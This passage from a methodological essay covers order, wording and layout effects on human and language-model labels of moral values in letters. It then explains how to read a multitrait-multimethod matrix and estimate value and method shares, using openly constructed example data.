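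Order affected philosophers' moral ratings about as much as non-philosophers' in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015). The study tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after a case in which somebody pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. Ratings of pushing and dropping moved by only 0.3 and 0.5. As a result, more participants rated pushing and diverting equally when diverting came second (45%) than when it came first (24%).

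Raters who score care and then fairness may likewise let the second score drift towards the first, which would add to any halo effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers took the gamble, against 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. The researchers asked half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the effects did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the problems in the study, or among those who said they already had stable opinions. A labelling team should probably not expect training, or an instruction to read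 carefully, to remove order effects.

A difference between answers to two wordings is not always an error. Another researcher had suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the same pattern should then have appeared in the second problem each person saw. Instead, the second answers shifted in the direction favoured by the first problem's wording. When a team compares two wordings of a care question, the raters may likewise have understood them as two different questions.

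*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) estimates how often framing changes people's verdicts. It replies to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects leave moral intuitions unjustified without further support. Demaree-Cotton took the difference between two groups' percentages as the share of people whose verdict depends on the frame. In one experiment, participants judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. In one order, 88% thought the lie worse when he told it to a friend than to a stranger, compared with 66% in the other order. By her method, 22% of verdicts depended on order and 78% did not. Across thirty statistically significant effects, the share of unchanged verdicts averaged about 80% and ranged from 60% to 96%. She thought 80% was probably good enough for an initial justification, and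 suspected that verdicts on clearer, everyday cases would be more stable.

The calculation assumes that nobody moves against the trend. In the car example, at least 22% of people must have changed their verdicts, but if some moved in each direction, the share could be as high as 46%. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) criticised the method because a difference between groups does not give the chance that a random person would change their verdict. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore gave the same people more than one version, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

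McDonald and colleagues also combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants that compared positive descriptions (lives saved) with negative ones (lives lost). In studies that gave each group one version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. That is a small effect on a single verdict, but labelling teams often record degrees. Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when the verdict stays the same. On a seven-point scale, a letter that moves from 6 to 5 under one wording still appeals to care, but its rank among the 200 letters has changed.

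The word used for the judgment also affects the ratings. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave people 15 short moral stories and asked about each act with one of four adjectives. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". If one study asks about wrongness and another about blame, they could therefore produce different estimates of how much wrongdoing the same stories contain, even when their participants hold the same views.

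Most of this evidence concerns verdicts. A labeller usually says which value a text appeals to without judging who is right, and that task may be less sensitive to these effects. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* describes a study in which framing did not affect people's judgments of which features of a case matter morally. A 1.0-point shift on a boxcar dilemma may therefore not predict the shift on a letter to the council.

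### Yes/no questions put to language models

Language models also have a problem with yes-or-no questions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so their decision or advice changed with the wording of the question. The researchers later adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked about both doing something and not doing it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average gap between yes and no was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

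The bias probably comes from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, while the version without that training did not. Companies train most chatbots in broadly similar ways, so other models may share the bias. If several models lean towards "no" when a form asks "Does this letter appeal to care?", they will agree about many borderline letters for a reason unrelated to care.

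*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* shows how to find out what causes such a lean. It asked newer models both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same courses of action, so a consistent model that says yes to one should say no to the other. It also printed "yes" first in half the questions and "no" first in the rest, which was necessary to separate a pull towards a word from a pull towards a position. On a scale where −1 is the strongest possible pull towards "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −.91 when "yes" came first, and the study's equations imply −.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −.70, is the pull towards the word "no". Half the difference, −.21, is a pull towards whichever answer came last.

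Balancing the order did not reveal the bias in another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also run without reasoning. Its gap on the yes/no questions was only −.08. When the study replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer, Luna leaned towards the affirmative answer by .42, regardless of that answer's label or position. Reasoning reduced the largest biases in the panel but did not remove all of them.

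Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments, which had not controlled for how the options appeared, could not be upheld.

### Five screen layouts for the same tweets

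The best controlled evidence on layout comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 917 people in the US to mark hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
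|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen produced the lowest share of both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two layouts, people marked each label more often when it came in the first round than in the second, possibly because they were tired by then. An earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite found a larger order effect, with people marking 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

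The researchers also compared each tweet's majority label across layouts. Agreement corrected for chance was .63 to .74 for offensive language but only about .48 to .60 for hate speech. The layouts don't explain all of this disagreement. Each majority comes from three people, and two groups of three would disagree about many tweets even if their screens were identical. The sample also deliberately included tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

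Kern and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labels from each layout, and the results suggest that much of the disagreement is noise. The classifiers' hate speech predictions agreed across layouts at .75 to .84, much better than the labels did, and classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout. Training on thousands of labels averages out individual raters' quirks, so a large, consistent effect of layout on particular tweets should have shown up in the predictions. This evidence is only suggestive, since classifiers with the same design and training tweets would tend to agree anyway. The shifts in the overall shares are better supported because each share comes from about 9,000 judgments.

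### The same tweets with language models

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models apply the same two labels to the same 3,000 tweets. They varied whether the model judged the two labels separately or together (in either order), whether it received tweets one at a time or six at a time, and whether the prompt asked for a confidence score. Each model ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

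With the model and design fixed, repeated runs agreed at a median of .91, again corrected for chance. When only the design changed, median agreement fell to .76. Noise between runs is unlikely to explain the drop, because the second comparison used the most common answer from each design's three runs. Testing the labels only by repeating a prompt would have missed this effect of design. Agreement with the human majority label was .54.

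Some of the .91 may come from context. Reiter and colleagues put tweets into batches at random but kept the batches fixed, so in those designs each tweet had the same five neighbours in every run. Any influence of the neighbours would raise agreement between runs, just as it does for people who work through one file. A team that sends texts to a model in batches should reshuffle the texts for each run.

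The share of tweets marked as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and design. To compare models with people, Reiter and colleagues left out the designs that asked for confidence, because no human layout had asked for it. They then calculated how much the share of tweets with each label varied between designs.

| | Human layouts | Language model designs |
|---|---|---|
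| Offensive language, standard deviation | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Hate speech, standard deviation | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The effects were 1.4 and 1.9 times as large in models as in people, though the comparison is rough because the designs differed. On individual tweets, models agreed with themselves across designs better than groups of people agreed across layouts. This may not mean that design affected models less, because each human layout also had different raters, whose noise lowers agreement without changing the total much.

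A pilot with people would not have predicted what the models did. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets marked as offensive by 6.0 percentage points for people but raised it by 2.7 for models. The effects also varied by model, as sending tweets in batches of six raised the share labeled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Asking for a confidence score also changed the labels, so it is not a neutral way to find unstable ones.

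With sampling error alone, the margin on the estimated share of offensive tweets is 1.5 points either way. When Reiter and colleagues added the variation from designs and models, the range was 12.8 points, and 17.7 for hate speech. These figures describe a tool chosen at random from their set, which had no Claude or Gemini models. The researchers also kept the wording and definitions constant, so a study that varied those might find more variation.

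These effects were measured on labels for offensive language and hate speech, and their sizes may not carry over to labels for values like care or authority. The mechanism should carry over, since labelling a value also means applying a written definition to an ambiguous text. Kern and colleagues cite survey research showing that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts, and "does this appeal to fairness?" seems closer to a question about opinion. Reiter and colleagues tested whether labels were stable and did not claim that the labels captured hate speech.

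### Shifts that a correlation cannot show

A uniform shift leaves correlations unchanged but can still make a study's totals wrong. In a constructed example, ten letters have these care ratings under one layout:

2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6

A second layout raises each rating by one point. If the team counts a letter as an appeal to care when it scores 5 or more, three letters qualify under the first layout and five under the second. Either set of ratings can be used to find which letters appeal most to care, but neither can support a claim that 30% of letters to the council appeal to care. The correlation matrix would not reveal this problem, so a multitrait-multimethod study has to compare average scores and shares separately.

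A change in threshold alone lowers the correlation between yes/no labels. The three letters that qualify under the first layout all qualify under the second, and the letters rank in the same order under both, but the two sets of yes/no labels correlate at only .65. A low correlation between yes/no labels can therefore occur because one group is stricter, even when both groups agree on which texts appeal most to care.

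Kern and colleagues' results show how to check whether layouts differ only in how strict they make raters. In the two layouts furthest apart on hate speech, raters marked 26.8% and 33.5% of tweets. If the majority labels differed by the same amount, and only because one layout made raters stricter, their chance-corrected agreement would be about .84. It was .56, so strictness can explain only part of the disagreement. The rest must come from noise or from layout effects that vary by tweet.

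A uniform shift does less harm to comparisons. If the team uses one layout throughout and it adds a point to every letter's score, the difference between letters from two districts is unaffected. But if one district sends mostly furious letters and the question raises the scores of furious letters more than others, part of the difference between the districts will come from the question.

### Running the check

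The hypothetical team can test for shared order and wording effects before it labels all 200 letters in three formats. It recruits eight people for the rating form and writes two versions of the care question, "How strongly does this letter cry out for care?" and "How far does this letter ask readers to protect someone who could be hurt?" Four raters get each version. Within each group of four, two score care before fairness and two do the reverse. A program generates and saves a separate random order of the letters for each rater.

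Recording the order also lets an analyst test whether scores drop after a letter with a strong appeal, or drift as the raters get tired. A fixed order doesn't allow this test because each letter always has the same position and follows the same letter.

The eight raters form 28 pairs. The team correlates each pair's care scores, then averages the correlations by what the two raters had in common.

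| | Same wording | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Same order of values | .56 | .43 |
| Different orders of values | .49 | .38 |

In this constructed result, different wordings lower agreement by about .12, and scoring the values in a different order lowers it by about .06. The .38 in the bottom right is the agreement between raters who share neither. It would be the best of the four figures to report, though it still includes the effects of anything all eight raters share, such as the seven-point scale. Only four pairs share both wording and order, so two people who happen to think alike could produce a difference of this size. To check for this, the team should repeat the calculation with each rater left out in turn.

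The team should then compare the average care scores under each wording. The editors balanced the collection so that heat is unrelated to care, so furious and calm letters should receive about the same average. Suppose that under "cry out" the furious letters average 4.4 and the calm ones 3.0, while under the second wording the averages are 3.8 and 3.6. The first wording clearly raises the scores of furious letters, and the team should drop it. If neither wording had an obvious fault, the team could keep both, average the scores, and report how much the results differ between them.

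The other formats need the same treatment. For choices between two texts, the team should swap which letter appears on the left, so that a habit of picking the left one cancels out. Even when a language model gets each letter in a fresh conversation, the team still has to vary the order of the values, the order of the options and their labels. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs with the same texts and the same model, and repeating this for each model a team is considering. Two designs can reveal a problem, but they can't show how much results would vary across all reasonable designs, and a team can easily run many more with a model.

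Two different people should write the two wordings, since one author is likely to put the same slant into both.

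## Reading the matrix by Campbell and Fiske's criteria

After the checks on order and wording, the team in the constructed example labels all 200 texts, with four people using each format. This produces nine columns of scores, one for each value in each format, and the team correlates every pair of columns. In the constructed matrix below, "choice" stands for the Bradley-Terry scores from choices between two texts. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between scores for the same value from different formats are in bold.

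| | Rating: care | Rating: fairness | Rating: authority | Choice: care | Choice: fairness | Choice: authority | Free text: care | Free text: fairness | Free text: authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: care | (.72) | | | | | | | | |
| Rating: fairness | .54 | (.72) | | | | | | | |
| Rating: authority | .40 | .43 | (.72) | | | | | | |
| Choice: care | **.42** | .21 | .04 | (.58) | | | | | |
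| Choice: fairness | .21 | **.42** | .08 | .34 | (.58) | | | | |
| Choice: authority | .04 | .08 | **.42** | .14 | .19 | (.58) | | | |
| Free text: care | **.36** | .18 | .04 | **.42** | .21 | .04 | (.52) | | |
| Free text: fairness | .18 | **.36** | .07 | .21 | **.42** | .08 | .34 | (.52) | |
| Free text: authority | .04 | .07 | **.36** | .04 | .08 | **.42** | .20 | .23 | (.52) |

Each reliability is the correlation the team would expect between its panel of four raters and another panel of four using the same format. In the first constructed example, .72 was the agreement between two single raters. Now that each rater has a separate random order, two raters agree at only about .39, and .72 is the reliability of the average of four.

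The bold figures form the *validity diagonals*. Campbell and Fiske used the term heterotrait-monomethod for correlations between different values in the same format, such as the .54 between care and fairness ratings. The other 18 figures are heterotrait-heteromethod correlations, between measures that share neither value nor format, and serve as a baseline. In real data, the correlation between care ratings and fairness choices would differ slightly from the one between fairness ratings and care choices, but they are equal here to keep the table readable.

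Each reliability needs to exceed only the other figures in its own row and column, and in the constructed matrix each one does. If one did not, a set of scores would agree better with a measure of something else than with a repeat of itself. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* and Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* state that the reliabilities should be the highest figures in the whole matrix. Taken literally, that rule is broken here, because the correlation of .54 between care and fairness ratings is higher than the free-text reliability of .52, but those two figures are in different columns.

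### Agreement between formats

The first of Campbell and Fiske's four criteria is that the correlations on the validity diagonals should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify looking further. With 200 texts, the standard error of a correlation is about .07 if the true correlation is zero, so the smallest validity figure, .36, is about five standard errors from zero. The matrix meets the criterion.

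There is no fixed threshold for a "large enough" correlation. In the data on trainee psychologists, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at .31 to .46 on the four most valid traits, and Campbell and Fiske considered those data typical of the best personality ratings. Text labels should probably be held to a higher standard, because all the raters read the same letter, whereas trainees and their teammates see different sides of the same person.

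### The same value against different values

Under the second criterion, each validity figure should be higher than the figures in its row and column that share neither value nor format. For example, care ratings and care choices correlate at .42. Care ratings correlate at .21 with fairness choices and .04 with authority choices, and care choices correlate at .21 with fairness ratings and .04 with authority ratings. Each of the nine validity figures has four such comparisons, and all 36 meet the criterion. The narrowest margin is between ratings and free text, where the validity figure is .36 and the comparison figure is .18.

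Campbell and Fiske admitted that this requirement looks too obvious to need stating, but published measures often failed it. One of their examples was a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its subtests, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated at only .23 to .31 with one another, but at .29 to .40 with subtests of general mental ability that used different kinds of task. These correlations gave no evidence that the test measured anything separate from general ability.

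The comparison still works if two formats share some method variance. If the coder of the free text had borrowed the rating form's definitions, and this raised every correlation between ratings and free text by .15, the validity figure would rise from .36 to .51. The correlation between care ratings and fairness in free text would also rise, from .18 to .33, so the margin would stay at .18. Campbell and Fiske called this evidence of relative validity, and thought it was perhaps all that researchers could hope for in practice.

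The .36 can be read as the amount of agreement about the value only if the formats share no method variance. The best evidence on this comes from authority, which the team expected to be almost unrelated to the other two values. Authority correlates with them at only .04 to .08 across formats, so the formats seem to share very little method variance. This isn't conclusive, because a negative correlation between two values could cancel out a positive one between two methods.

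### Value against format

The third criterion is harder to meet. Care scores from one format should correlate more highly with care scores from another format than with fairness or authority scores from the same format. The choice scores pass, with validity figures of .42 and a highest same-format correlation of .34. Free text passes by only .02, since its care scores correlate at .36 with care scores from ratings and at .34 with its own fairness scores.

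The rating scale fails. Its validity figures are .42 with choices and .36 with free text, while its ratings correlate at .54 for care and fairness, .43 for fairness and authority, and .40 for care and authority. The validity figure is higher in only two of the twelve comparisons, both between .42 and .40. Given the standard error, the differences between .42 and .43 and between .42 and .40 are too small to be conclusive, but the gap between .36 and .54 is harder to dismiss.

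This failure is common. Campbell and Fiske expected it in most research on individual differences, and even the made-up matrix they used as an illustration meets the criterion for only one of its three methods.

Care and authority correlate at .40 on the rating scale, .14 in the choices and .20 in free text, but at only .04 when the two scores come from different formats. All the formats use the same letters, so the relationship between the values in the letters can't have changed. Campbell and Fiske took this kind of drop as the sign of method variance, provided the reliabilities are comparable. Some of the drop may come from chance errors, because a rater who misreads a letter can get both its care and authority scores wrong, whereas mistakes by different people in different formats are unrelated.

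The rating scale has the highest reliability (.72, against .58 for choices and .52 for free text), but it separates the values worst, with the highest average correlation between different values (.46, against .22 and .26). Marsh and colleagues treat this comparison of averages as a fifth guideline. A team that chose among the three formats by rater agreement would have kept the rating scale. The high agreement and the poor separation probably have the same cause. If all four raters react to a letter as a whole in the same way, they agree more on each value, and their scores for different values also move together.

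### The order of the correlations between values

The fourth criterion concerns the pattern of correlations between values. On the rating scale, care and fairness correlate most highly (.54), followed by fairness and authority (.43), then care and authority (.40). The order is the same in the choices (.34, .19, .14), in free text (.34, .23, .20) and wherever the scores come from two different formats. The team had predicted that care and fairness would be the closest pair. The rating scale raises all three correlations.

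With only three values, this is weak evidence. Three correlations can fall in only six orders, so a random pattern in the second format would match the order in the first format one time in six. The fairness-authority and care-authority figures are also never more than .05 apart, so sampling error could easily reverse them in real data. Campbell and Fiske had 22 traits in the trainee data, so they had 231 pairs. They correlated the 231 figures from teammates' ratings with the 231 from self-ratings and got .84, which is much more convincing. Marsh and colleagues use the same calculation and call it the profile-similarity index. For the constructed ratings and choices, the index is above .99, but it is based on only three pairs of numbers.

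### Finding the cause of a failure

Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to use the matrix to decide what to do next, such as replacing a method or defining a concept more precisely. A criterion can fail for several reasons, so researchers need a further test for each one.

| Pattern in the matrix | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low correlations between formats for the same value | One format is a poor measure | Add another format, and see which of the original two agrees with it |
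| | The value is ill-defined, so each format draws out a different idea of it | Ask raters in each format to explain their scores for the same ten letters; rewrite the definition and repeat |
| | Raters have no stable judgment to measure | Give the same raters the same letters some weeks later, and see whether they agree with themselves |
| High correlations between values within one format | Halo | Have different people score each value; the correlations should fall |
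| | The values really go together in these texts | Look at the same pair in other formats and in texts that separate the values; the correlations should remain |
| High correlations between different values across formats | The formats share something, such as a set of definitions or a language model | Replace one with a less similar format |
| | The values overlap | Add a value that should be unrelated; its correlations should stay near zero |
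| A different order of correlations in one format | Chance | Repeat with new texts |
| | The format changes what a value means, or makes the scores ipsative | Ask raters what they took each value to mean; check the scoring |

When two formats disagree about a value, the rest of the matrix may show what one of them is measuring instead. Campbell and Fiske describe a study that scored people's behaviour in groups and their responses to pictures of groups. Of the picture test's scores, the one for giving opinions best predicted how often people showed disagreement in the real groups. Researchers with a good theoretical reason to expect this could have counted that score as a valid measure of disagreement.

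Care and fairness ratings correlate at .54, well above the .34 in the other two formats, which suggests halo. But care and fairness also correlate at about .20 when the scores come from different formats, so part of the overlap is probably in the letters themselves.

A high correlation within a format can also reflect the values themselves more than it seems to. Marsh, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted statistical models to data from three studies. In each study, the "method" components of at least some models apparently captured trait differences as well as, or even instead of, method differences. Comparisons with outside criteria supported this interpretation. The rating scale might similarly pick up how morally charged a letter is overall, which a project on moral language could reasonably want to measure. The constructed team can check this against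 its editors' record of which letters are furious. If furious letters get higher ratings than calm ones on all three values, anger is at least part of what the ratings have in common.

Researchers may be too quick to blame the method. Fiske (1997), in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, observed that they readily discard a flawed method but keep their constructs until a matrix shows a problem. By contrast, he noted, physicists can measure temperature in about twenty ways that agree closely, and they have a theory that explains why each one works. Psychology has no such theory of its methods. When two methods disagree, researchers have to change either the methods or their idea of the construct. Fiske doubted that the matrices published since 1959 were any better than the poor ones in the original paper.

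### Counting comparisons

All 36 comparisons for the second criterion succeed, but they are not independent evidence because they reuse the same nine columns. In the trainee data, each validity figure had 42 comparisons. Campbell and Fiske applied a rough sign test, which treats each comparison as a coin flip, and counted a trait's validity as significant at the .001 level if it had ten or fewer failures. They called the assumption that the comparisons are independent "dubious". In the constructed matrix, each validity figure has only four comparisons, so by the same test even a perfect record would happen by chance one time in sixteen.

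A better approach is to test the difference between two correlations directly. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) provide free software for this, *cocor*, and warn against the common mistake of concluding that two correlations differ because one is significant and the other is not. The appropriate test depends on whether the correlations have a column in common. The .42 between care ratings and care choices and the .54 between care and fairness ratings both involve care ratings, so the test also uses the correlation between care choices and fairness ratings, .21.

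One of the standard tests in the package gives these results for the constructed matrix:

| Comparison | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Care ratings with care choices (.42) against care with fairness ratings (.54) | .12 | .10 |
| Care ratings with care in free text (.36) against care with fairness ratings (.54) | .18 | .02 |
| Care with authority ratings (.40) against care ratings with authority choices (.04) | .36 | below .001 |

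Only two of the rating scale's ten failures are clear on their own, one for care and one for fairness. Both compare the free-text figure of .36 with .54. The evidence that the rating scale adds method variance is much stronger. Diedenhofen and Musch say that no test is best in every situation, but in their example, with 291 people, nine tests gave similar *p*-values, between .005 and .007. Their software compares only two correlations at a time, while the tests that Marsh and colleagues propose can compare whole groups of correlations.

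Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe a method by Hubert and Baker that tests the whole matrix at once by calculating how often random labels would produce an equally good result. The nine constructed columns can form three groups of three in 280 ways. Random grouping gives an average within-group correlation of .23. Grouping by value gives .40, the highest of all 280, so the probability of doing this well by chance is 1 in 280. This significance test applies only to the matrix as a whole, and the rating scale's problems don't affect its result.

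### Unequal reliabilities

Noise lowers correlations, so a format with noisy scores can pass a comparison that a more reliable format would fail. The standard correction for reliability adjusts for this.

| Correlation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with choices, same value | .42 | .65 |
| Ratings with free text, same value | .36 | .59 |
| Care with fairness, ratings | .54 | .75 |
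| Fairness with authority, ratings | .43 | .60 |
| Care with fairness, free text | .34 | .65 |

The correction helps the rating scale a little. Its validity figure with choices is now .05 above the correlation between fairness and authority ratings, though both of its validity figures are still below the .75 correlation between care and fairness ratings. The correction also reverses the result for free text, which passed with .36 against .34 but now fails with .59 against .65. The low reliability of free text had made its care and fairness scores look less closely related than they are.

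The corrected figures are provisional because they are less precise than the observed ones. If the same people's chance errors affect both care and fairness scores, the correction also exaggerates the correlation between them. The team would do better to get more writers per letter before deciding whether free text separates care from fairness.

### Assumptions behind the comparisons

Schmitt and Stults report another early objection, that the criteria assume without saying so that methods are unrelated to one another and to the traits, and that each method affects all traits equally. If the rating scale inflated scores for care and authority but not fairness, care and authority could be the closest pair on that scale but the most distant pair in the other formats, and the team might mistakenly attribute the difference to the values.

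One response is to measure a suspected bias and remove it statistically. In a 1978 study that Schmitt and Stults describe, Holzbach asked for an overall rating of each employee alongside ratings of particular qualities, then removed the effect of the overall rating from the others. The average correlation between supervisors' ratings of different qualities fell from .62 to .12. But the procedure assumes that the overall impression is entirely halo, and good employees may really be good at several things. The constructed team could ask raters how angry each letter is and remove the effect of that score more safely, because its editors made anger unrelated to the values.

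Reading a matrix still takes judgment when the analysis is more elaborate. Several researchers reanalysed five of the trainee psychologists' traits. Campbell and Fiske had doubted only the ratings of "unshakable poise". Schmitt and Stults report that one factor analysis kept all five traits, another supported only four and cast doubt on "cheerful", and a third analysis by another method indicated that all five were distinct. In their review, different methods usually gave the same result when a matrix clearly met or clearly failed the criteria, but gave different results in borderline cases. Trochim compares reading a matrix to a doctor's reading of an X-ray, and accepts that researchers can legitimately reach different conclusions.

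Even the division into traits and methods is partly a choice. Campbell and Fiske rearranged Thorndike's data so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary became the traits, and social and abstract content became the methods. The validity figures became same-method correlations and vice versa, and comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity. Correlations between measures that shared neither trait nor method stayed the same, so Campbell and Fiske considered comparisons with these correlations the most generally useful.

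### The choice of formats

The result also depends on which formats the team includes. Suppose the team had used only the seven-point form and a slider version. In both, value and method each have a weight of .6, as in the first constructed example, and the two method effects correlate at .9.

| Constructed correlation | Within each form | Between the two forms |
|---|---|---|
| Same value | (.72) | .68 |
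| Care with fairness | .54 | .50 |
| Fairness with authority | .43 | .40 |
| Care with authority | .40 | .36 |

This matrix meets all four criteria. The .68 correlation is far from zero and higher than every correlation between different values, and the order of those correlations is the same throughout. Yet the ratings are no better than before, and nearly half of the .68 comes from method variance shared by the two forms. The only warning is the .36 correlation between care and authority across the two forms, which the team would notice only because it had written down beforehand that the two values should be nearly unrelated.

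## Estimating how much of a label is value and how much is method

A rating form and its slider version can produce a matrix that meets all four criteria even though nearly half of their agreement is method variance. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons show which correlations are larger, but a team deciding whether to keep a format also needs to know how much of the variation in its care ratings comes from care, how much from the rating scale and how much from chance.

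In the simple score model, where *a* is the weight of the value and *b* is the weight of the method, *a*² is the *value share* of the variance in the scores, *b*² is the *method share*, and the rest is noise.

### Shares from three correlations

If two formats have unrelated method effects, their care scores correlate at the product of their value weights. The constructed matrix contains three such products:

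*a*(ratings) × *a*(choices) = .42
*a*(ratings) × *a*(free text) = .36
*a*(choices) × *a*(free text) = .42

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the weights for choices and free text, leaving the value share of the ratings:

*a*(ratings)² = .42 × .36 / .42 = .36

The same steps give a value share of .42 × .42 / .36 = .49 for choices and .36 × .42 / .42 = .36 for free text. A format's reliability is its value share plus its method share, so its method share is its reliability minus its value share.

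| Format | Reliability | Value share | Method share | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | .72 | .36 | .36 | .28 |
| Choice between texts | .58 | .49 | .09 | .42 |
| Free text | .52 | .36 | .16 | .48 |

Method accounts for half of what the rating scale measures reliably. Choices are noisier but reflect the value more, and adding raters can reduce the noise. With unlimited raters, the value share would rise to .84 for choices (.49 / .58) but only to .50 for ratings.

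The correlations between different values can be used to check the method share. Care and fairness correlate at .21 when one is measured by ratings and the other by choices. Dividing .21 by .42 gives a correlation of .50 between the values themselves. The values therefore account for .36 × .50 = .18 of the .54 correlation between care and fairness ratings. The remaining .36 matches the method share in the table. In real data, this check and the subtraction may give different figures, because reliability also includes format effects on a single value, such as those from a faulty definition of fairness. If subtraction gives a much larger method share than the check does, the team should look for a fault of that kind.

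With 200 texts and only the care scores, the value share of .36 has a standard error of about .09, so a share anywhere from about .2 to .55 is plausible. Sampling error can even produce a negative method share, which is impossible. If the correlation between ratings and free text came out as .28 instead of .36, the value share of choices would be .42 × .42 / .28 = .63. That is more than their reliability of .58, so their method share would be −.05.

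### When two formats share a language model

The calculation fails if the formats' method effects are correlated. Suppose one language model produces both the ratings and the free-text codes, and the two method effects correlate at .5. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) gives the general formula, which multiplies this correlation by both method weights and adds the product to every correlation between a rating and a free-text code. With method weights of .6 for ratings and .4 for free text, each of those correlations rises by .5 × .6 × .4 = .12.

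| Ratings with free text | Unrelated method effects | Linked method effects |
|---|---|---|
| Same value | .36 | .48 |
| Care with fairness | .18 | .30 |
| Fairness with authority | .07 | .19 |
| Care with authority | .04 | .16 |

The estimated value share of the ratings is now .42 × .48 / .42 = .48 instead of .36. The estimate for free text also rises to .48, which leaves an apparent method share of only .04. Choices, the only format that did not involve the language model, have not changed, but their estimated value share falls from .49 to .37 and they now look the least valid.

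The gap between agreement on the same value and the care–fairness baseline is still .18, so the evidence for what Campbell and Fiske called relative validity remains despite the link. The gap equals the product of the two value weights times one minus the correlation between the values, here .36 × (1 − .50), so it is not itself a value share. The team can recover the .36 if it estimates the .50 from an independent pair of formats, such as ratings and choices.

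The correlation between care and authority can also help reveal method variance shared by two formats. It is about .10 when estimated from ratings and choices (.04 / .42), but .33 when estimated from ratings and free text (.16 / .48). Both pairs of formats describe the same letters, so a difference this large suggests that one pair shares method variance. This check works best if the shared effect raises scores on all the values about equally.

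Correlations between methods may often be this large. Podsakoff and colleagues used earlier estimates in which the average correlation between methods ranged from .33 for measures of job performance and satisfaction to .57 for aptitude. By their figures for attitudes, measures of two unrelated attitudes would correlate at .23, and measures of two perfectly correlated attitudes at only .52.

### Factor models and their assumptions

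Factor models estimate all the shares at once from the whole matrix. In *confirmatory factor analysis*, the researcher specifies which unobserved factors influence each column of scores, and software looks for the weights that best reproduce the correlations.

The *correlated-methods model* is the closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning:

score for value *i* in format *j* = *a*ᵢⱼ × valueᵢ + *b*ᵢⱼ × formatⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

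The model allows values to correlate with each other and formats to correlate with each other, but not values with formats. Marsh and colleagues call it a "gold standard" only in concept, because it often fails in practice. It can fail even when there seems to be enough information, as with three values and three formats, which give 45 observed variances and covariances for 33 unknowns. The software may find no stable solution, or it may report a negative error variance or a correlation above 1.

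Marsh and Bailey (1991) tested how often the correlated-methods model gives a usable solution. They built 255 matrices from the answers of 1,556 American boys, treating four waves of data collection as the methods, and simulated another 180. The model succeeded on 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. It did better with seven traits, four methods and large samples. For small matrices with small samples, it failed on all the real data and 90% of the simulated data. A study of three values, three formats and 200 texts is close to those conditions.

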